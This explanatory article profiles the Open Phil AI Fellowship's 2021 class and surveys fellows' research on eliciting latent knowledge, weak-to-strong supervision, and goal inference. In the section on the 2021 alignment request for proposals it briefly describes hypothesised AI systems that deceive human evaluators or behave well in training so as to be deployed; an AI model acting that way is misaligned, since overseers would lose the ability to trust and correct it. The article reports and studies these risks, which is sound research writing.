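# The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship's 2021 Class and Its Fellows' Research

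## Who was in the 2021 class, and had the fellowship turned toward safety by then?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship funded PhD students in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, chose a class of fellows every year from 2018 to 2022. The April 2021 class was the smallest, with five members: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Their interests ranged from interpreting language models to the incentives that algorithms create for the people they evaluate.

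Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The fellowship had few conditions. Each year it gave a fellow a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs, and it covered tuition and fees. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD and could be renewed after that, according to the programme page, Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*. A student selected before starting the PhD would receive $250,000 over five years, excluding tuition and fees, and a student entering the third year would receive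 $150,000. The stipend and research money were the same in the autumn 2019 call, as listed in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* by Rutgers University's GradFund, and in the October 2020 call that produced this class, as posted on UCSB GradPost, a site for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Fellows could change topic within AI and machine learning, since Open Philanthropy did not treat the plans in an application as a commitment. They could also move their funding to another university or defer it during an internship, and Open Philanthropy offered to do its best to accommodate fellows who wanted to work outside academia. These promises come from a version of the programme page that is probably later than the 2021 award, but the "broad mandate" to work out which research is most valuable appears in every class announcement from 2018 on.

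### Four fellows or five?

Burns was about to start a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, where Jagadeesan was in her first year. Davis and Mu were at Stanford University, and Tan was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the 2021 class profiles on Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page, Burns wanted to use language to control and interpret machine learning models, and Mu wanted to use it to make models easier to interpret and better at generalising. Davis worked on how much computation and memory are needed to learn detailed representations of complex systems. Jagadeesan studied the incentives that decision-making systems create, and Tan studied how to infer people's goals and values from models of how they reason.

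Open Philanthropy chose the five fellows from 397 applicants, or about one in 79, compared with about one in 38 a year earlier. Daniel Dewey was the grant investigator, the staff member who examined the case for the award. He had also investigated the three earlier classes, working with Catherine Olsson in 2020. Three of the five profiles name a PhD adviser, and in each case at least one adviser had already worked with a fellow from an earlier class. These advisers were Noah Goodman at Stanford, Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT, and all three of Jagadeesan's advisers at Berkeley (Moritz Hardt, Michael I. Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt).

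Open Philanthropy's page on the class profiles five fellows but describes a grant of about $1,000,000 to "four promising machine learning researchers". Open Philanthropy (2021) again counted four in its newsletter of 15 July 2021. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* entry for 2021, however, lists about $1,300,000 for five researchers.

Neither organisation seems to have published an explanation for the difference. It may come from counting one more fellow, since $1 million among four people is $250,000 each and $1.3 million among five is $260,000 each. But the two organisations' totals can differ even when their counts agree. For the class of 2018, both count seven fellows, but Good Ventures gives $1,135,000 and Open Philanthropy gives $1,245,000. Open Philanthropy also warned that its totals were estimates, which it might revise as tuition costs and exchange rates became clear. Five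 is the safer figure for the size of the 2021 class, since Open Philanthropy presents all five people as 2021 fellows. It is unknown whom the count of four leaves out.

The amounts in the table come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* grant list, and the other figures come from its class announcements.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Amount over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
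| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 profiled, 4 in the text | 397 | $1,000,000 (Good Ventures: $1,300,000) |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | $1,840,000 |

That comes to 41 profiled fellows and about $8.7 million. The 2022 fellows received more than the 2022 amount because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, paid half the cost of five of their fellowships.

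### What Open Philanthropy asked of applicants

The class announcements show that the fellowship was concerned with AI risk from the start, rather than turning toward safety by 2021. In 2018 Open Philanthropy said it had chosen its first fellows for their academic record, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and because they wanted to put the "long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" at the centre of their work. It used the same sentence for every later class, changing only the number of applicants. It filed all five grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It also repeated a paragraph in all five announcements, arguing that AI may change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did, that the change will most likely be for the better, and that the risks are nonetheless significant.

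A sentence that stayed the same for five years may reflect a settled policy, or it may be a template that nobody rewrote. The calls for applications are better evidence because they stated what students had to show.

In its October 2020 call for applications, as reproduced by UCSB GradPost, Open Philanthropy asked for academic and technical ability and a wish to raise the chances of "positive outcomes from transformative AI". Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Students interested in any AI research topic could apply. Burns, Davis, Mu, Jagadeesan and Tan met these broad criteria, which a student could satisfy by working to prevent disasters or to make the benefits of AI larger or quicker to arrive.

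The criteria on the current programme page are narrower. Open Philanthropy looks for students interested in research that makes it less likely that advanced AI will pose a global catastrophic risk, which it defines as a scenario destabilising enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or cause extinction. Applicants had to write a two-page research statement covering what they wanted to work on, why they cared about it, and how it related to those risks. They could satisfy the readers either by proposing work on topics Open Philanthropy already thought valuable or by reasoning carefully about how another topic related to catastrophic risk.

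Davis's profile shows how the difference could matter. According to the profile, he is motivated by the potential of AI advances to speed up progress in technology and its adoption. That directly answers a question about positive outcomes, but answering one about catastrophic risk would take a further argument. Davis may well have had one, but it isn't in the profile.

Open Philanthropy probably set the narrower test after it had chosen the five fellows of 2021. The programme page is undated, but it mentions Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, both of which started in 2021. It also names Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal as the staff who would read the statements, and leaves out Dewey, who had by then given up his post as programme officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy calls him its former programme officer in its description of a $175,000 grant for his own alignment project, which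 Beckstead investigated. Its *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* page dates that grant to May 2021, a month after the award to the 2021 class. The programme page most likely belongs to the next call for applications, which went out in October 2021 and led to the class of 2022, the last one.

Even then the change was incomplete. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), a notice to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list dated 15 October 2021, still invited students who wanted to make the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a focus of their work. The fellowship was probably using this older phrase and the newer test at the same time.

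### The list of alignment topics

More than half of the programme page is a guide to research topics, nearly all of it about AI alignment. Open Philanthropy defines this as the problem of building AI systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", even after they far surpass those designers at a wide range of tasks. The guide groups the topics under three headings.

Reward learning is about getting a system to learn a goal that is too complicated to write down. Open Philanthropy's example of a badly specified goal is an instruction to maximise the money in a bank account, which a capable enough system might carry out by committing crimes. One of the methods in the guide is inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person as a roughly rational agent, works backward from the person's actions to a goal, and then helps with that goal. The weak point is the model of the person.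 If it misdescribes how people's actions relate to their values, the system can behave arbitrarily badly. (Tan's research takes up this problem.)

Reliability concerns how a model performs on inputs unlike those in training, including inputs an adversary has designed to cause errors. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Open Philanthropy hoped interpretability would also help with reward learning, since a supervisor who could read a learned goal could check whether it would motivate good behaviour.

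It is unclear whether this guide was already on the fellowship page in October 2020, when the 2021 class applied. It was probably there in some form by August 2021, because an early draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* from about then links to an "examples" section of the page. Several of the guide's general readings date from 2016 and 2019, which is equally consistent with a list that staff had built up over years and a new list that drew on well-known papers.

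The October 2020 call welcomed any topic in AI, so any list of alignment topics published with it could only have been a set of suggestions. Open Philanthropy treats the list on the current page the same way, saying that it expects and encourages applications on topics not listed.

### Alignment and safety in the fellows' profiles

The selection could have changed even though the wording did not, and the published profiles allow a rough check. A profile counts if the stated aims of the fellow's research include aligning AI with human values, preferences or intentions, learning or inferring human values, or safety. Related words such as "robust", "reliable", "fair", "interpretable" or "trustworthy" do not qualify a profile on their own, nor do the names of advisers or institutions.

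By this rule, only one of the ten profiles in Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2020 class qualifies, that of Dan Hendrycks, who wanted to identify the components of safe AI and measure models' alignment with human values. Leqi Liu, who worked on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, narrowly fails to qualify. Two of the five 2021 fellows qualify: Burns, who hoped to make AI "aligned with human values", and Tan, who wanted to infer human goals and values accurately. Mu, Jagadeesan and Davis do not, and none of them comes especially close.

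Going by Open Philanthropy's descriptions, seven of the eleven fellows in the 2022 class plainly meet the rule: Cassidy Laidlaw, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Lauro Langosco, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. Two more are arguable. Adam Gleave's profile emphasises "value learning" but doesn't specify whose values, and Qian Huang's is about aligning machine reasoning with human reasoning.

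One of the seven fellows in the 2018 class qualifies (Felix Berkenkamp, for safety guarantees in robots), as do two of the eight in 2019 (Smitha Milli, for value-aligned systems, and Siddharth Karamcheti, for agents that act safely). Including the 2020 class, four of the 25 fellows before 2021 qualify, or 16%. If each new fellow had the same 16% chance of qualifying, a class of five would contain two or more who qualify about 18% of the time, so the 2021 figure could easily be chance. A class of eleven, like the one in 2022, would contain seven or more only about once in two thousand tries, so something did change that year.

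It is less obvious what changed, because the seven include all five fellows whose cost Open Philanthropy shared with the Future of Life Institute. Those five had also won the institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships, and its *Fellowships* page describes its programmes as support for researchers in AI governance and existential safety. Without them, two of the remaining six fellows qualify, which is much the same proportion as in 2021, or four of six if the arguable cases are counted. Open Philanthropy still chose to make all of them fellows, but a good part of the jump came from students whom a second, safety-minded funder had also picked. The profiles are also brief, and the word "alignment" was coming into fashion, so a student with the same research plan might have used it in 2022 but not in 2019.

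On this evidence, the fellowship had not turned toward safety by the 2021 class, at least in what it required of applicants. Open Philanthropy had worried about catastrophe since 2018 and ran the fellowship because of that worry, but in October 2020 it still let students decide what the worry implied for their research.

### The 2021 request for proposals and the pause

The clearest sign of a turn toward safety in 2021 came from outside the fellowship. On 28 October, two weeks after the notice for the next class, Bergal posted a request for alignment research proposals on the forum LessWrong, titled *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. Anyone working in academia, in industry or independently could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. The deadline was 17 January 2022, after a one-week extension.

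In the finished *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Beckstead and Bergal describe what Open Philanthropy feared, which was that systems would come out of training with goals nobody wanted and seek power in pursuit of them. Human evaluators might be unable to judge very complex behaviour, or a system might learn to deceive them. A system might also do well in training, then competently pursue the wrong goal once its circumstances change. In the worst version, it behaves well during training so that people will deploy it. Open Philanthropy wanted projects on measuring and forecasting such risks, techniques for improving human feedback, interpretability, and "truthful and honest AI". The last of these included getting models to report accurately what they believe, which is close to the question that Burns took up as a PhD student.

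These grants also had much stricter conditions than the fellowship, which let fellows drop the topic they had applied with right after winning. Applicants had to explain how their project would help with the failures on this list, or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI leaves humanity with little or no influence over the future. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months.

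The resulting grants, made in April 2022, also totaled well above what the fellowship gave all five of its classes. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* page lists them at $14,459,002, though Good Ventures' entry of the same title lists $16,604,737. Ruth Fong, a 2018 fellow who was by then at Princeton, was among the recipients for interpretability.

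There has been no class since 2022. Open Philanthropy posted a notice on the programme page that the fellowship would take no new applications that year and was "on pause until further notice". The notice has no date or explanation, and it is still up under the Coefficient Giving name. The funder has continued to fund this kind of research through open requests for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes 21 areas of technical AI safety in which it wanted proposals.

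## How did Collin Burns try to find out what a language model knows?

Collin Burns had only broad goals when he won the fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy, he was interested in using language to control and interpret models, and he hoped to make AI systems more trustworthy and more helpful for human decision making. His earlier work had measured models against answers that people already had. His website lists two such papers from 2021, which introduced tests of general knowledge and mathematical problem solving. At Berkeley, he settled on the problem of how to get true answers from a model when nobody has an answer key.

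Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, began with the ways training can lead a model to produce false output. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. One trained to write what people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. A bigger model won't necessarily do better, because the problem is what training rewards. But truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may represent it internally even when its output is false. Burns and his colleagues therefore proposed ignoring the output and looking for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

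Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had posed a similar problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge", as a theoretical question about the worst case. Burns and his co-authors treated it as a question they could test on existing models.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses yes-or-no questions without needing their answers. The researchers turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", one of which must be true. They run both through the model and record its activations.

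The activations for the two statements differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", regardless of which is true. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from the activation of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

They then train a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the statement is true. Without labels, training has to rely on the way probabilities ought to behave. It minimises the sum of two penalties, or losses:

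consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe trained on this loss alone could give every statement a probability of one half, which is consistent but useless, so the confidence loss penalises that.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04. The table compares these losses with those for other outputs on the same pair.

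| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, the researchers average p(yes) and 1 − p(no). With 0.9 and 0.2 that gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The last row of the table implies that cats are not mammals, yet it has the same total as the first. Training therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". In their evaluations, the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which relies partly on the correct answers. They also described how one could in principle choose the assignment without those answers.

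They tested the method on six language models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, choosing the ending of a story and answering factual questions. They mainly compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means giving the model a question without examples and taking the answer with the higher probability. They adjusted this baseline so that each answer came up half the time. Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the adjusted baseline. These averages leave out one model, T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the method still missed much of the information in the activations. The gain over the adjusted baseline varied a lot by model. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but fell from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa.

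The researchers cared less about beating prompting than about finding a method that would still work when the model's output was false, so they put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For a model called UnifiedQA, this cut zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the unusual prompt itself may have caused UnifiedQA's drop. The paper includes no test on a model that was actively lying, the case that worried the researchers most.

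### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these losses. The argument for the method had been that few features of a language model other than truth would do so. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" statement and 0 for the "No" statement when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities would always sum to one and the smaller would always be zero, so both losses would be zero, even though the number of words has nothing to do with the answer.

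This proves that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a probe as simple as a weighted sum could express them. So Farquhar and his co-authors, who worked at Google, also ran experiments. They took movie reviews, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but when the words were added, accuracy fell to chance and a substantial number of the probes sorted banana from shed perfectly. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

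Real texts rarely end in a random word, so the next experiment was more realistic. The prompt now included the opinion of someone named Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, on sorting texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's general position but never gave her answer. Almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion on texts about companies, although they did fairly well on the other texts.

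The Alice result is the more serious problem because a model trained on human writing has to represent what people believe as well as what is true, and the two often differ. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

The consistency idea may have contributed little to the method's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried a standard technique that finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, and it reached 70.1% accuracy, about one point less than their own method.

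Contrast-consistent search still did well on the unaltered prompts, and with a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion emphatically to get an equally clear effect. But the method is meant for questions whose answers people can't check, and on those a user couldn't tell whether the probe had found the truth or Alice's opinion.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

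By December 2023, when this criticism appeared, Burns was at OpenAI and had switched to accepting poor supervision and seeing how far a model could surpass it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model able to write complicated code probably also has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to get the model to use what it already knows, which researchers call elicitation, and doesn't have to teach it anything new.

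The question was whether people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. To study it with the models of 2023, the team put a small model in the place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to see how well it could do, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

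performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 60% of the gap. If the student were also right only 60% of the time, it would have recovered none of the gap.

The team used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied by task.

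On 22 standard language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The team then added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the added term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

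On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Training in steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, improved the results.

The weakest results were on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. These results matter more than the benchmark scores because developers use reward models to train assistants on human feedback, and the team used OpenAI's own ChatGPT data. They concluded that such training will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

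One problem was that the student models began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap between the two models in reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that peak requires the correct labels, which nobody would have in the real problem.

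Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why a small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human. A future model will probably represent human behaviour very well, so it might easily predict what its human supervisor would say, errors included. The student models in these experiments may have had no such existing representation of a small model's errors. They had also trained on large amounts of human text, in which people perform tasks like these at a human level. Superhuman knowledge may not be demonstrated like this in the training data and could be harder to draw out. Both differences suggest that the real problem is harder than the one tested.

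Later work by other researchers points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification tasks and checks the theory in experiments. The main limits come from the weak supervisor's quality and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student should not train too long on weak labels. If this carries over to human supervisors, weak-to-strong training would help least on the questions people are worst at judging.

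### Unsupervised elicitation

Burns, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which went back to using no labels from outside the model. Its method has a model label a set of examples and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The method searches for the set of labels that scores best on two criteria.

The first is mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. If the labels mark correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, the model can recognise the pattern and use it to predict each label. Labels would also be very predictable if they were all the same, so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as true.

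There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, but less often as the search goes on.

The team tested the method on Llama 3 models and also retested contrast-consistent search. The table gives accuracy in percent.

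| Task | Contrast-consistent search | New method | Training on labels from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |

The retest was not independent, since Burns worked on both methods. But the team treated the older method generously, reporting its best result across the model's layers and using the better of the two ways to assign true and false.

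Wen and colleagues were suspicious because their results were so close to those from training on correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated the findings on a different model with separate code. They also tried a task at which the model beats people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators got 60% right, while the new method and training on correct labels both reached about 80%.

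In the most practical test, the team trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. One learned from a reward model trained on the new method's labels, and the other from a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two equally on average, but it scored the version without human labels higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

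The paper also contains the closest thing to a reply to Farquhar. It attributes contrast-consistent search's frequent failure to find knowledge to the many other prominent features that satisfy the same logic, and it proposes mutual predictability as the solution. This probably solves only part of the problem. A model would struggle to predict labels that depended on whether a question had an even number of words, so the new method should avoid arbitrary patterns of that kind. Alice's opinion is harder to rule out. If every example states it, labels that follow it are at least as easy to predict from one another as correct labels are. None of the paper's main experiments includes a competing feature like this.

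One experiment showed a limit of the method. The team built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. As the team expected, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had no way of knowing about this preference. The method can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model, so people still have to check that the model has understood what they want, which is hardest on the questions where they would most like to use the method.

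### Wrong answers to easy questions

Burns later co-authored *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which deals with mistakes that anyone can check. The paper reports that when a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, the model replies that the sum is wrong but then gives 13 as the right answer, so it evidently has the sum right.

They think this happens because developers build the later stages of training from separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, and models also learn accidental patterns in them. If the requests in a coding dataset are unusually formal, for example, a model may learn to answer formal language with code.

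The team built an automated search for such failures. One model writes prompts with various combinations of features, another scores the replies, and the search concentrates on the features that cause the most failures. When the team searched for cases in which a model wrongly contradicts the user, 52% of the 75 final results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were real failures, compared with 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see the problem, because the search was designed to find it. Most kinds of failure recurred when the team reworded the prompts and sampled many more replies.

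The open model Tülu 3 had the highest rate, at 85%. Its developers have released its training data, which Murray and colleagues used to trace many of its failures to specific patterns in the examples. In 2022 Burns had attributed the gap between what a model knows and what it says to imitation and fallible raters. Carelessly combined training data is a more mundane cause, and developers can look for it directly.

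### Career and the 2026 appointment

Burns went from Berkeley to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where he had worked since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile Hansen cites in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to head its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier AI models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) uses a newer name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The appointment ended within days. It lasted four days, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026).

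Hansen, citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal battle with the administration over limits on military use of its models. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Mitchell's sources said Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead.

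## How did Tan Zhi-Xuan and Meena Jagadeesan model the people around an AI system?

Tan studied how a machine could work out what a person wants, and Jagadeesan studied people and firms that change what they do because an algorithm judges or ranks them.

Tan's approach, as Open Philanthropy described it in 2021, relied on models of "bounded reasoning", or reasoning with limited time, memory and attention. Tan had published a first version the year before. (Tan is the surname, but the papers carry the citation name Zhi-Xuan, as Zhi-Xuan explains on a personal website.)

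### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would have led someone to plan them. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal given actions) is proportional to P(goal) × P(actions given goal)

Suppose someone is equally likely to want A or B, and then takes a detour. A person who wants A would take it with probability 0.20, and a person who wants B with probability 0.05. The probability that this person wants A is then (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 0.8. The detour was unlikely either way, but it was four times as likely if the person wanted A.

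Numbers like 0.20 and 0.05 are difficult to get because they depend on how people plan. A perfect planner would never take a pointless detour, so both probabilities would be zero and the formula would give no answer. A planner's mistake can also lead an observer to rule out the right goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a maze with three gems, where each key opens one door. In one run, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it should have collected two more keys first. An observer who assumes perfect planning would then give the blue gem a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

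Earlier researchers modeled people's mistakes as random noise in each action. This accounts for slips, but not for someone who consistently carries out a bad plan because they didn't think far enough ahead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore built the limits into their simulated agent's planning. The agent searches for a plan but stops after exploring a random, usually moderate, number of possible states. It then heads for the most promising state it has found and plans again when the partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

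To infer the goal, they used a particle filter, a method that tracks many guesses, called particles, at once. Each particle combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After each observation, the program extends any plans that have run out and gives more weight to the particles whose plans fit what happened. When too few particles have most of the weight, it drops low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones. In the detour example, suppose the program starts with 100 particles for each goal. The detour would be in the plans of about 20 particles for A and 5 for B, so 20 of the 25 particles that fit, or 80%, would be for A.

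The team tested the method on four simulated tasks. They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which works out in advance how a slightly noisy agent would pursue each goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions.

| Task | Possible goals | New method | Earlier method | Earlier method, shown the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
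| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Identifying cyberattacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The earlier method did no better than guessing on the maze and the cyberattacks because its calculations had not converged. It also averaged 154 seconds per step in the maze, compared with 0.86 seconds for the new method. The last column shows how the earlier method performed when given information that no real observer would have. Even with that advantage, it was behind the new method in three of the four tasks after a quarter of the actions.

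These tests favoured the new method, since many of the paths came from the same planning model that it assumed. The evidence from people is encouraging but comes from few participants. Eight people guessed the agent's goal on ten paths. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with those of the earlier method that was given the paths in advance. On paths produced by five people, the new method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. But it always chose from a short list of goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted that human goals do not come from such a list. They also warned that governments and security companies were likely to use mature versions of the technology for surveillance.

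*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), one of Tan's later papers, adds what people say to the evidence about their goals. A language model estimates how likely a person with each goal would be to say the observed words. If the person who took the detour then says something that has probability 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B, the words cancel the evidence of the detour and the two goals are equally likely again. Actions can also clarify words, so when someone walking towards a red door asks for "the key", the assistant can tell which key to bring.

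The researchers tested this in a grid of doors and keys and in VirtualHome, a simulated household. Their system identified goals much more accurately than GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and than methods that used only the instructions or only the actions. Its inferences also correlated strongly with those of human raters.

### The case against preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They criticise four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

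A preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons, which a system would need to predict what the person would endorse in a new situation. Some options may also have no ranking. A person choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom may find neither better, without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and one number must be higher or the two must be equal.

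The usual defence of utility functions is that people with gaps in their preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose this person swaps the democracy plus $100 for the secure country, then swaps the secure country for the democracy alone. Neither swap looks like a loss, but the person ends up $100 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap. If the rule is reasonable, a rational agent does not need a complete ranking, and engineers are free to build systems without one.

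Preferences also change, sometimes through reflection and sometimes through addiction or oppression. A system that aims to satisfy current preferences may do so by changing them, for example by steering a user towards requests that are easier to fulfil. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that satisfied preferences can't show whether a system respected people's agency or shaped what they came to want.

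Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. They argue that a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others. Agreed norms can also override majority preferences, for example by giving copyright holders a veto over a model that most users might enjoy because it can reproduce copyrighted stories.

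Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that "a good assistant" is not too vague to build, because developers already train models towards such ideals. When raters compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a norm, even though developers call them preferences.

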